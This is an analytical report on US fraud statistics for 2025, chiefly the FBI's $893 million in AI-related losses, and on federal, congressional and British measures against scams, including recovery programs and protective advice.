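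Even Gallup's 7% looks too high when compared with IC3's records. It would mean that about a million people who lost money in 2025 told federal law enforcement. IC3 received about a million complaints that year, but if the share involving a loss was the same as in 2024 (30%), only about 300,000 came from people who had lost money. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the low end of the range for the 7% is still around 650,000 people.

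Some victims may have contacted other federal agencies or an FBI field office. Others may have misremembered which agency they reported to, or thought a 2024 scam happened in 2025. Survey researchers call this dating error *telescoping*, and it inflates the number of victims. If Gallup's respondents made it often, the true figure is below 15.1 million.

### A multiplier from 2017

In *The Scam Economy* (2026, updated in July), the Consumer Federation of America tries to account for unreported fraud by multiplying every IC3 loss total by 7.1. This raises the estimate of total losses from the reported $20.877 billion to $148.2 billion, and of AI-related losses from $893 million to $6.3 billion.

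The Consumer Federation's factor of 7.1 comes from a survey by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Statistics. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) reported that about 14% of fraud victims had gone to the police. The Consumer Federation reasons that real losses must therefore be 7.1 times the reported ones. It calls this factor conservative because some studies find reporting rates of 4–5%, which would imply a factor of 20 to 25.

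The reasoning works for the number of victims but not for the amount lost, because people who lose more are more likely to report it. In the 2017 survey, victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for those who did not. The 14% who reported had lost $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion total, or 45%. Total losses were therefore about 2.2 times reported losses, less than a third of the multiplier the Consumer Federation used.

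Morgan's tables also show how much reporting varies by type of fraud. The last two columns below are calculated from her figures.

| Type of fraud | Victims who told the police | Factor for victims | Factor for dollars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Relationship and trust | 37.0% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| Phantom debt | 31.5% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Prize and grant | 17.2% | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| Employment | 12.7% | 7.9 | 4.4 |
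| Products and services | 10.0% | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Charity | 8.9% | 11.2 | 8.0 |
| All types | 14.0% | 7.1 | 2.2 |

The rows for employment and charity are based on very few cases. Relationship and trust fraud, which includes romance scams and scammers posing as relatives in trouble, has the lowest factors in the table. The survey suggests that victims of this type of fraud had reported 71% of their losses to the police. The Consumer Federation nevertheless multiplies IC3's losses from confidence/romance fraud by 7.1, which raises them from $929 million to $6.6 billion.

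The table omits investment fraud, which makes up 71% of AI-related losses, because the survey found ten or fewer victims, too few for a reliable rate. The survey also covered only fraud against individuals, so it can't be used to scale up the reported figures for business email compromise, ransomware or corporate data breaches. A company that loses millions may be more likely to call the FBI than a person who loses $200, if only because its insurer or auditors may ask for a report.

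However, the factor for IC3's losses could be well above 2.2. The 14% used to estimate it is the share of victims who told the police, and the share who told IC3 must have been lower. About 10% of victims told any federal consumer agency, a group in which the survey included IC3, the FTC, the tax service and others.

IC3 recorded $17.7 billion in losses from cyber-enabled fraud, or about $14.7 billion without business email compromise. Gallup's survey estimate of $68 billion is 4.6 times the smaller figure, or 2.3 to 7.8 times across the estimate's confidence interval. The comparison is rough because Gallup included offline scams, while IC3's figure includes losses by some businesses and people abroad. Gallup's survey is also weak at measuring very large losses.

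Multiplying the AI total by 2.2 gives about $2 billion, and multiplying it by 4.6 gives about $4.1 billion. The Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion is within the plausible range, but near the top. All these results correct only for unreported fraud. They show what IC3's AI total might have been if every victim had filed a complaint and mentioned AI as often as the real complainants did. The multiplication also inflates any losses wrongly counted as AI fraud. For example, a $25,000 loss to a trading bot that never existed adds $177,500 to the estimate when multiplied by 7.1.

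A test on older data also suggests that 7.1 is too high. IC3's reported losses were about $1 billion in 2015, and multiplying them by 7.1 gives around $7 billion. The 2017 survey that produced the factor found only $3.2 billion in losses from all personal fraud, online and offline. Part of the difference comes from business losses and from very large losses, which the Bureau capped to protect respondents' identities.

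Survey estimates of fraud vary widely. In 2017, the Bureau of Justice Statistics interviewed about 51,200 people, ten times as many as Gallup, and found that 1.25% of adults had been victims in the previous year, compared with Gallup's 6% for 2025. Fraud has certainly grown since 2017, but the surveys also defined it differently. For example, the Bureau of Justice Statistics asked about seven specific types of fraud and excluded buyers who got all their money back from the seller. Its estimate ranged from 0.78% to 1.6%, depending on how strictly it defined a victim.

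The Consumer Federation also wrongly says in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". IC3's $20.877 billion total already includes AI-related losses, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion estimate. The group also reports that true losses rose 25.8% in a year, but it multiplied both years by the same factor, so this is simply the growth in IC3's reported losses. The figure would be wrong if the share of victims who report changed.

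### Why the FBI and FTC totals cannot be added

The FTC's total for 2025, $15.9 billion, is the other official figure for fraud losses. Adding it to IC3's $20.9 billion would count much of the money twice.

Gallup's results suggest that more than half of the scams reported to federal law enforcement were also reported to the FTC. Victims reported 10% of scams to the FTC and 7% to federal law enforcement, but only 13% to at least one of the two, so about 4% went to both. The 13% comes from only 59 respondents, so the overlap could be considerably smaller or larger. The FTC's database also includes reports from other agencies, which may add to the overlap.

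Investment fraud is the largest source of losses in both the FTC's data, at $7.9 billion according to AARP, and IC3's, at $8.6 billion. The two totals probably include many of the same victims.

The FTC and IC3 totals also cover different things. As the Consumer Federation of America notes, the FTC counts consumer fraud online and offline, so its total can include a check mailed to a fake charity. IC3 counts internet crime, which includes $3 billion in business email compromise as well as extortion and data breaches. Adding the two totals would therefore give a figure with no clear meaning, even if every duplicate report were removed.

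For the same reason, neither total can be used to correct the other. Gallup compares its $68 billion with the FTC's figure, which it rounds to $16 billion, and concludes that real losses are more than four times the reported ones. Using IC3's total instead would give a ratio of about three, although the victims and their losses are the same.

### What criminals write about AI

Researchers who study criminals' own discussions generally find a smaller role for AI than security companies describe. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to a chatbot). They found 97,895 matching discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely,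 and one researcher went through more than 20,000 others. They later added discussions up to July 2026.

The researchers found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Skilled criminals used it much as other programmers do, to check errors and write routine code. Beginners got little out of it because they could already download working scripts. Sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots with the safety rules removed, and many forum members asked for free access, but hardly anyone discussed whether these products had helped them commit a crime.

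The researchers think outside accounts are exaggerated for understandable reasons. Much of the published evidence consists of striking individual cases from security companies, which have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Laboratory studies show what well-equipped experts can make an AI model do, which may be very different from what criminals find worth the trouble when they already have an old method that works and costs nothing.

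Fraud is a partial exception to the findings of Hughes and colleagues. They did see AI changing criminal practice in social media bots, manipulation of search results, scammers' first emails, and some romance scams. These are forms of mass communication, and several are close to the schemes behind IC3's AI-related complaints. The researchers' skepticism applies most strongly to hacking, which accounts for very little of the $893 million.

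The forums also provide little evidence about the crime that produces most AI-related losses. The study deliberately focused on the online underground and left out serious organized crime, but the FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to organized groups in Southeast Asia. A worker in one of their compounds gets prompts from a manager and doesn't need to ask strangers for advice.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) sorts posts on Dread, a dark web forum, into six stages of fraud, from acquiring tools and skills to taking the money. Most discussion of AI concerned tools and skills. The stages of carrying out the fraud and taking the money contained only 8 references to AI among more than 1,000 events, and the first came 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

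This matches what the scam insiders said about their work, in which AI helped with early conversations and senior staff took over when the victim was about to pay. AI seems to make preparation easier without replacing the people who complete the crime.

But many members of a forum may use AI even if they rarely mention it. In the posts about tools and skills, where AI came up most, messages about it attracted no more attention than others. *All the Pieces Matter!* interprets this as a sign that AI has become routine. Fraudsters may soon have as little reason to mention a chatbot as most people have to mention a spell checker. Counting references to AI on a forum could then miss much of its use, as counting them in complaints to IC3 can.

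### Is $893 million a floor?

Security writers often treat the FBI's total as a minimum. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* calls it "a floor, not a ceiling", on the grounds that it includes only the AI that victims recognized and reported. Like the FBI, SecureWorld cites the gap between AI-related and total investment losses as evidence.

The $893 million is not strictly a minimum, because some of those losses involved no AI. If fake AI products account for all the AI-related investment complaints, which the data do not rule out, removing them would leave $261 million. A true minimum would count only losses from cases in which someone had confirmed the use of AI.

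The argument that the total is too low is stronger. IC3 complaints without the AI label had losses of about $20 billion. If criminals used AI in cases that make up just 4.5% of that money, AI-enabled losses would exceed $893 million even if none of the 22,364 labeled complaints involved AI. Fraud that victims never reported would add to the losses.

The true share of fraud involving AI very likely exceeded 4.5% in 2025. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounts for more than a third of all reported losses, and every insider asked about AI described using ChatGPT daily. Barracuda's researchers found AI-written text in 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025. Neither source is a random sample of fraud against Americans, but both would have to be badly unrepresentative for the true share to be below 4.5%.

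That argument counts any use of AI, however minor. The skeptical researchers are mostly interested in how much AI changes crime, which could be a much smaller number. Suppose that scammers who use a chatbot take $100,000 from each of 100 people, and that 90 of them would have lost the same amount without the chatbot. The scammers used AI to steal $10 million, but AI is responsible for only $1 million of the loss.

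By this standard, $893 million could be too high. Even if criminals used AI in all $7.2 billion of reported cryptocurrency investment fraud, AI would have to be responsible for about 12% of those losses to account for $893 million. The experiments in which volunteers trusted a chatbot more than a person make an effect of that size believable, but none measured how much money people would hand over.

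## What is being done about these losses, and does it work?

After requests from IC3, banks froze $679 million in 2025, equal to about 3% of the year's reported losses. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, and banks cannot reverse cryptocurrency transfers. Federal prosecutors have since restrained over $1 billion in cryptocurrency linked to scams, but the public record doesn't show how much has reached victims.

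### Freezing a bank transfer

IC3's Recovery Asset Team, which dates from 2018, runs the Financial Fraud Kill Chain, a procedure for freezing a fraudulent transfer before the money moves on. The FBI tells victims to start by contacting their bank at once, asking it to recall the payment, and requesting any indemnification documents. In these documents, one bank typically promises to cover the other's losses if the recall is a mistake. The victim then files an IC3 complaint with the full transaction details.

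The team contacts the bank that received the money and asks it to freeze whatever is left. If the money has already gone to another account, the team asks the next bank to freeze it. For transfers abroad, the team works with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, FBI offices in other countries and foreign police.

Suppose a company sends $100,000 to a criminal's account. By the time the company reports the fraud, the criminal has moved $60,000 to a second bank and withdrawn $30,000 in cash. The first bank can freeze only the remaining $10,000. If that bank quickly identifies the second account, the team may also save the $60,000 sent there, but the $30,000 in cash is gone.

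In 2025 the team used the procedure in 3,900 incidents, in which criminals tried to steal $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679.0 million of that, or 58%. The 326 international incidents were 8% of the incidents but accounted for a quarter of the frozen money.

An ordinary victim's chances of having the money frozen are much worse than 58%. The 3,900 incidents equal fewer than one in 250 complaints, and the average attempted theft was about $298,000, 14 times the average loss across all complaints. The team can use the procedure only for bank transfers. For people over 60, it used the procedure in 642 incidents involving $65.4 million, less than 1% of that group's reported losses. Banks froze half of that $65.4 million.

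The method of payment explains much of this. Bank transfers made up 86% of reported transactions in business email compromise (BEC), while cryptocurrency made up 72% in investment fraud. A cryptocurrency payment goes straight to an address the criminal controls, with no receiving bank to hold it. Investigators can follow the money on the blockchain, but they can usually freeze it only if it reaches a company willing or legally required to help. Between 74% and 83% of AI-related losses also had the Cryptocurrency descriptor, depending on which of the FBI's two totals is right, so the kill chain can do little about most of them.

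Late reports are the other main obstacle. A victim of investment fraud may not suspect anything until months after the first payment. Even a prompt report may not be enough when criminals take over a bank account, because they can make 50 or more transfers to different banks at the same time.

One victim's report can protect another. In April 2025, the Oregon city office sent $6 million to a fraudulent account that the team had asked the receiving bank to freeze a month earlier, over the Missouri home buyer's payment. Because of that freeze, the bank questioned the new transfer and asked the city's bank to check the instructions, which led to the recall.

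In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 after an email from someone posing as their attorneys. Their real attorneys tried to reach the receiving bank without success. After the buyers complained to IC3 and the team requested a freeze, the bank confirmed that it was holding the full amount. The FBI doesn't say whether its request prompted the hold or the bank had already acted.

### Warning people who are still paying

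Operation Level Up tries to stop losses earlier. The FBI and the Secret Service launched it in January 2024 to find and warn people who are in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. IC3 complaints help agents find these people. For example, a victim may report a fake platform that others are still using.

In 2025 agents notified 3,780 victims, 78% of whom had not known they were being scammed. That is probably the best evidence that the program is useful, since these people had no reason to stop paying. Agents also referred 38 victims to a specialist for suicide intervention.

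The FBI estimates that the 2025 warnings saved victims $225.9 million, or about $59,800 each. An April 2026 Justice Department press release, *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*, describes the savings as money that victims "otherwise would have sent to their scammers". Neither agency explains how it calculates the savings.

Agents may ask victims how much they had planned to send. The FBI's examples include a man about to cash out $750,000 from his retirement account and a woman about to sell her house to invest $500,000. Counting such plans as prevented losses could make the estimate too high, because a buyer might have backed out of the house sale, a relative might have stepped in, or some victims may keep paying after the warning. The estimate could also be too low, because victims can't report payments that the scammers had not yet asked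 for.

A better estimate would need a comparison group, which agents could create without making anyone wait longer than they already do. When agents have more names than they can contact in a week, they could choose at random whom to contact first, then use blockchain records to compare how much each group sent before the second was contacted.

The program is also small. It notified 3,780 people, a number equal to about 6% of the 61,559 complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025. Some of the people it reaches don't believe the warning. In *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible*, by the television station WRTV, one victim said of the FBI's warning email, "I thought it was a scam."

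### The Scam Center Strike Force

In November 2025 the US attorney's office in Washington, D.C., set up the Scam Center Strike Force with the Justice Department's Criminal Division, the FBI and the Secret Service. It targets the compounds behind cryptocurrency investment fraud, and the people and services that support them.

In April 2026, the Strike Force announced charges against two managers of the Shunda compound in Myanmar. One of them allegedly supervised a worker who took more than $3 million from a single American. The Strike Force also seized 503 fake investment websites that Operation Level Up had identified through victims, and a Telegram channel that recruited workers for a compound in Cambodia. Some of the channel's job postings asked for people with "American" accents.

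The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026) reports that the Strike Force acted against Xinbi, a marketplace for scam services, in September and helped close 13 compounds in Madagascar. In October the Strike Force charged six people based in Africa over fake investments in digital collectibles, according to Alaska Native News' *Scam Center Strike Force Expands Reach to Target Global Crime Syndicates* (2026). By then it had restrained more than $1 billion in cryptocurrency, up from $702 million in April.

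Some of these operations recover quickly. Investigators say that after Shunda fell in November 2025, the two managers moved to another compound in Cambodia and tried to carry on. After the Strike Force seized a website belonging to the Tai Chang compound, a similar-looking one replaced it. Raids may still raise the criminals' costs, but the number of closed compounds and seized websites doesn't show how much less they steal.

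Agents have also reviewed thousands of phones and hard drives from Shunda, which could show how often workers there used AI, but the April announcement doesn't mention AI.

On November 24, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had acted in more than 400 cases against over 800 defendants since March. FBI director Kash Patel said the bureau's Operation Blackout had seized nearly $17 billion, warned more than 11,000 Americans, and prevented over $690 million in losses. Markovic (2026) reports in *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* that the work also included 30 extraditions and the closure of more than 29 compounds.

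These totals probably include older work. The $17 billion probably includes the $15 billion in bitcoin that prosecutors in Brooklyn moved to seize from the chairman of Prince Group in October 2025. The figures for warnings and prevented losses look like Operation Level Up's running totals since 2024, which had reached 8,935 people and $562.7 million by March 2026. Both sets of figures average about $63,000 saved per person.

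### How much do victims get back?

Restraining cryptocurrency stops its holder from moving it. The government must usually win ownership of it in court, a step called forfeiture, before victims can ask for a share. Victims must document their losses, and the process is slow and doesn't guarantee payment.

Bureaucracy Times' *The Strike Force Counts What It Freezes* (2026), an article on a small site that draws mainly on official documents, found no public figure for how much of the $1 billion has reached victims. The Strike Force's director, Karen Seifert, told Congress in March that returning money was one of its goals, but the measures of success she listed included seizures, sanctions and prosecutions, not money returned. One television station reported in a headline that victims had received more than $800 million, but according to another version of the same story, the government had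 frozen that money.

Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *Scams in the US are at a record high*, interviewed 58 American victims for the Associated Press and the documentary series FRONTLINE. Only one had recovered any money, through a settlement with her bank. A widower named Simon had lost $800,000, which the reporters traced to a compound in Myanmar. Local authorities have since destroyed much of the compound, but Simon has not got his money back.

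Some victims owe tax on money that criminals took. Susan Bivins, a retired nurse, emptied her retirement accounts and sent more than $200,000 to someone posing as a federal agent. Withdrawals from such accounts can count as taxable income, and she received an $80,000 tax bill. Before 2018, some victims could deduct these losses. The 2017 tax law ended the deduction for many common scams, and Congress made the change permanent in 2025.

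### The March 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14390 on March 6, 2026. Its full text, in the White House's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), does not mention AI. The order gave officials 60 days to review existing efforts and 120 days to write a plan for dismantling the groups behind scam centers. The plan must create a unit to coordinate federal work against those groups. The order also directs the attorney general to pursue the most serious charges that prosecutors can prove. It directs the State Department to press countries that tolerate scam centers, using sanctions or visa restrictions if necessary.

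The most important part of the order for victims is a proposed Victims Restoration Program, which would pay them from money seized from scam groups. The attorney general had 90 days, until June 4, to recommend how to set it up. Bureaucracy Times had found no public recommendation by December 4. The order does not create the program or give victims a right to payment.

Coordination has been a problem. At least 13 federal agencies work on scams, each largely on its own, according to *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit office. Local police may know little about the federal work. Senator Maggie Hassan said that New Hampshire officers her office had contacted "weren't even aware" that the Strike Force existed, according to Capitol Releases.

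### Bills in Congress

Most of the fraud bills that have made progress in 2026 would apply whether or not the criminal used AI.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| National Office for Scam and Fraud Prevention | Coordinate government and private efforts from the White House | Introduced in the Senate on November 18 |
| GUARD Act | Let local police spend federal grants on fraud investigations | Passed the House in September |
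| Bill on financial exploitation | Let mutual funds delay sales if they suspect exploitation of an older or disabled person | Passed the House 414–2 in June |
| SIM box ban | Outlaw devices that make overseas calls look local | Announced by two House members around October 1 |
| NO FAKES Act | Give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness | Approved by a Senate committee on June 18 |
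| Tax Relief for Fraud Victims Act | Restore a tax deduction for losses to fraud | Before Congress in September |

Schoeff (2026) wrote in *Britt bill would launch national office to combat financial fraud* that it was unclear whether the Senate would act on the first three bills by the end of the year. A new Congress meets in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill not enacted by then. Senator Katie Britt's proposed national office would also develop standard terms for different scams, which could make IC3 and FTC figures easier to compare.

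The GUARD Act addresses a common complaint that fraud cases are too small for federal investigators and too complex for local police. It would let police use grants to hire analysts and buy tools for tracing cryptocurrency, according to *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* (Reddick, 2026).

#### Longer sentences

Another approach is harsher punishment. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which two House members introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for fraud committed with AI. Supporters can argue that AI lets one person harm far more people, and that the threat of a longer sentence gives prosecutors leverage over people who could identify the organizers.

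But prison sentences are already long. The Canadian who played a leading role in a grandparent scam was sentenced to 188 months, and prosecutors didn't have to show how the callers produced their voices. An extra penalty for AI would require them to prove its use, often without a recording. It would also do little to deter organizers who expect never to be tried in the United States. Prison doesn't always stop the calls, either. According to Markovic, prosecutors say gang members in Georgia prisons used smuggled phones to demand that people pay fines for missing jury duty. In November the Federal Communications Commission approved a rule that lets prisons jam such phones.

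#### Duties on companies

Under current US law, banks are rarely liable for payments that customers make themselves, even if a criminal deceived the customer. The argument for making banks share the loss is that they can spot an unusual transfer, delay it, and close accounts that receive stolen money, and would have more reason to do so if they lost money when they failed to. The House Financial Services Committee's July report on fraud (2026) discusses such delays, which the industry calls "friction".

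Banks reply that they already spend heavily on prevention. They can't hear what a scammer tells a customer, and stricter checks would also delay legitimate payments. R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, argues in *House Financial Services Committee “Fights Back” Against Consumer Scams* for sanctioning scammers rather than shifting the costs onto American banks. Sanctions put pressure on scammers, but they don't repay victims.

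Telephone companies can act before any money moves. In May 2026 the leaders of Congress's Joint Economic Committee told them that "too much of the burden of detection is falling on customers", according to the Associated Press (2026). PYMNTS's *Congress Wants to Unplug the Scam Call Factory* (2026) describes a ban on SIM boxes. The ban would make it harder for call centers abroad to use local numbers. Blocking more suspicious calls would also stop some genuine ones, and criminals could move to messaging apps.

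Social media platforms carry many of the fake endorsements that lead people into investment scams. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the NO FAKES Act would require platforms to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed. Before the vote, Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that a platform could be liable for up to $750,000 per work. Such a law could get fake celebrity advertisements taken down sooner. But large penalties might also lead platforms to remove lawful parody or news, and removing public posts can't stop a deepfake in a private call. The bill also gives its rights to the person imitated, so it helps the celebrity more than the investor who loses money.

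Lawmakers could also require companies that sell voice cloning to verify the speaker's consent, keep customer records, or mark the audio as artificial. That would make casual misuse harder and help investigators trace it. But criminals could switch to free software or foreign suppliers, and the burden would fall on honest users. A House Democrat has proposed a broader approach, making it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A victim would still need to identify the tool, which is hard after a single phone call.

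### Britain's reimbursement rules

Since October 2024, British banks and payment companies have had to repay most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer to criminals, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving companies split the cost equally, so a bank also pays if it lets criminals open accounts. The companies can refuse to repay customers who were grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

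In the first three months of Britain's reimbursement rules, victims tricked into transferring money got back 86% of the losses the rules covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. That is far more than most American victims can expect, but the reimbursement rate does not show that the rules reduced fraud. UK Finance, the banking trade association, reported that losses from such transfers rose 12% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, although the number of cases fell.

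The same British rules would cover only a small part of the AI-related losses reported to IC3. They exclude international transfers and cryptocurrency payments. They also exclude bank transfers to a victim's own account, and victims of investment fraud often move money to their own account at a real cryptocurrency exchange before sending it to the scammer.

### Which advice works against a perfect fake?

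Most protective advice is either to inspect the message or to check the request independently. Inspection becomes less useful as fakes improve, but a good independent check works equally well however convincing the fake is.

| Advice | Useful if the fake is flawless? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Look for distorted hands, odd shadows or a delayed voice | No | A good fake has no such flaws, and a real call may have a delay |
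| Pause before paying | Only if the person uses the time to check | A scammer who has built trust for months can wait |
| Call back on a number known beforehand | Yes | The person doesn't answer, or a criminal has taken over the number |
| Ask for a family password | Yes | A frightened relative forgets it, or the family accepts an excuse |
| Require a second approval for payments | Yes, if the second person checks separately | Both people trust the same email or video call |

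In July 2026 the FBI was still telling people to look and listen for flaws. People who follow this advice can catch a careless fake, but if they find no flaws, they may become more confident that the caller is real. The experiments on cloned voices also give little reason to rely on this advice.

Researchers don't seem to have run similar trials of callbacks or family passwords. The case for them rests mainly on how the fraud works. A criminal who has copied a grandson's voice still can't answer the grandson's phone unless he has also hijacked the number, and IC3 received only 971 complaints about such hijacking in 2025. The main weakness is that a frightened grandmother may never call her grandson back. A trial could measure how often people follow the advice under pressure, perhaps by making harmless requests to volunteers who have agreed to be called at some point.

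Pausing helps because distress scams depend on speed, but the phone call made during the pause reveals the fraud. A second approval at work also needs an independent check. In the Arup case, a second employee who joined the video call would have seen the same fake executives and might have approved the payments too. Companies could test second approvals with simulated payment requests, just as the German university tested its staff with phishing emails.

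None of this advice works well against investment fraud, the largest source of AI-related losses. The victim has often met the scammer online, so the only number they know to call is the scammer's, and a family password is no use with a stranger. Victims would do better to ask someone outside the conversation, such as a relative or an adviser they chose themselves, before sending anything. Operation Level Up gives some people this outside view, but usually only after they have started paying.

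### Criminals who pose as IC3

The FBI's July 2026 notice describes scammers who pose as the FBI or IC3 to defraud victims a second time. In one version, a victim recognizes the scam and threatens to report it. Someone posing as an FBI agent then contacts the victim on Facebook Messenger and sends a link to "update" the IC3 complaint. The link may install malicious software or collect more financial details.

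In another version, the AI-generated videos of a senior FBI leader send people to the fake IC3 website, where only the complaint page works and the other links lead back to the start. Victims enter their contact details and estimated loss, then receive a reference number and a promise that someone will contact them. The criminals then have contact details for people who have already lost money and want it back.

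Almost everyone who complained about these schemes said the scammers claimed to have recovered their money or offered to help recover it. Someone offered to put Simon, the widower who lost $800,000, in touch with the Secret Service for a fee. So little real help is available that such an offer can seem like the only chance of getting the money back.

IC3 has no social media accounts, never asks for payment to recover money, and does not contact people directly by phone, email or online chat, so people who know this can identify an impersonator even if the fake video is perfect. The FBI also advises typing IC3's address into the browser instead of using a search engine, where criminals can buy advertisements for imitation sites.

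They also create a problem for Operation Level Up, because real FBI agents do contact victims without warning. The woman who mistook the FBI's email for a scam was sensibly cautious. Anyone who receives such a message can look up the number of the nearest FBI field office and call to check whether it is real. If the message is real, they should stop sending money at once.
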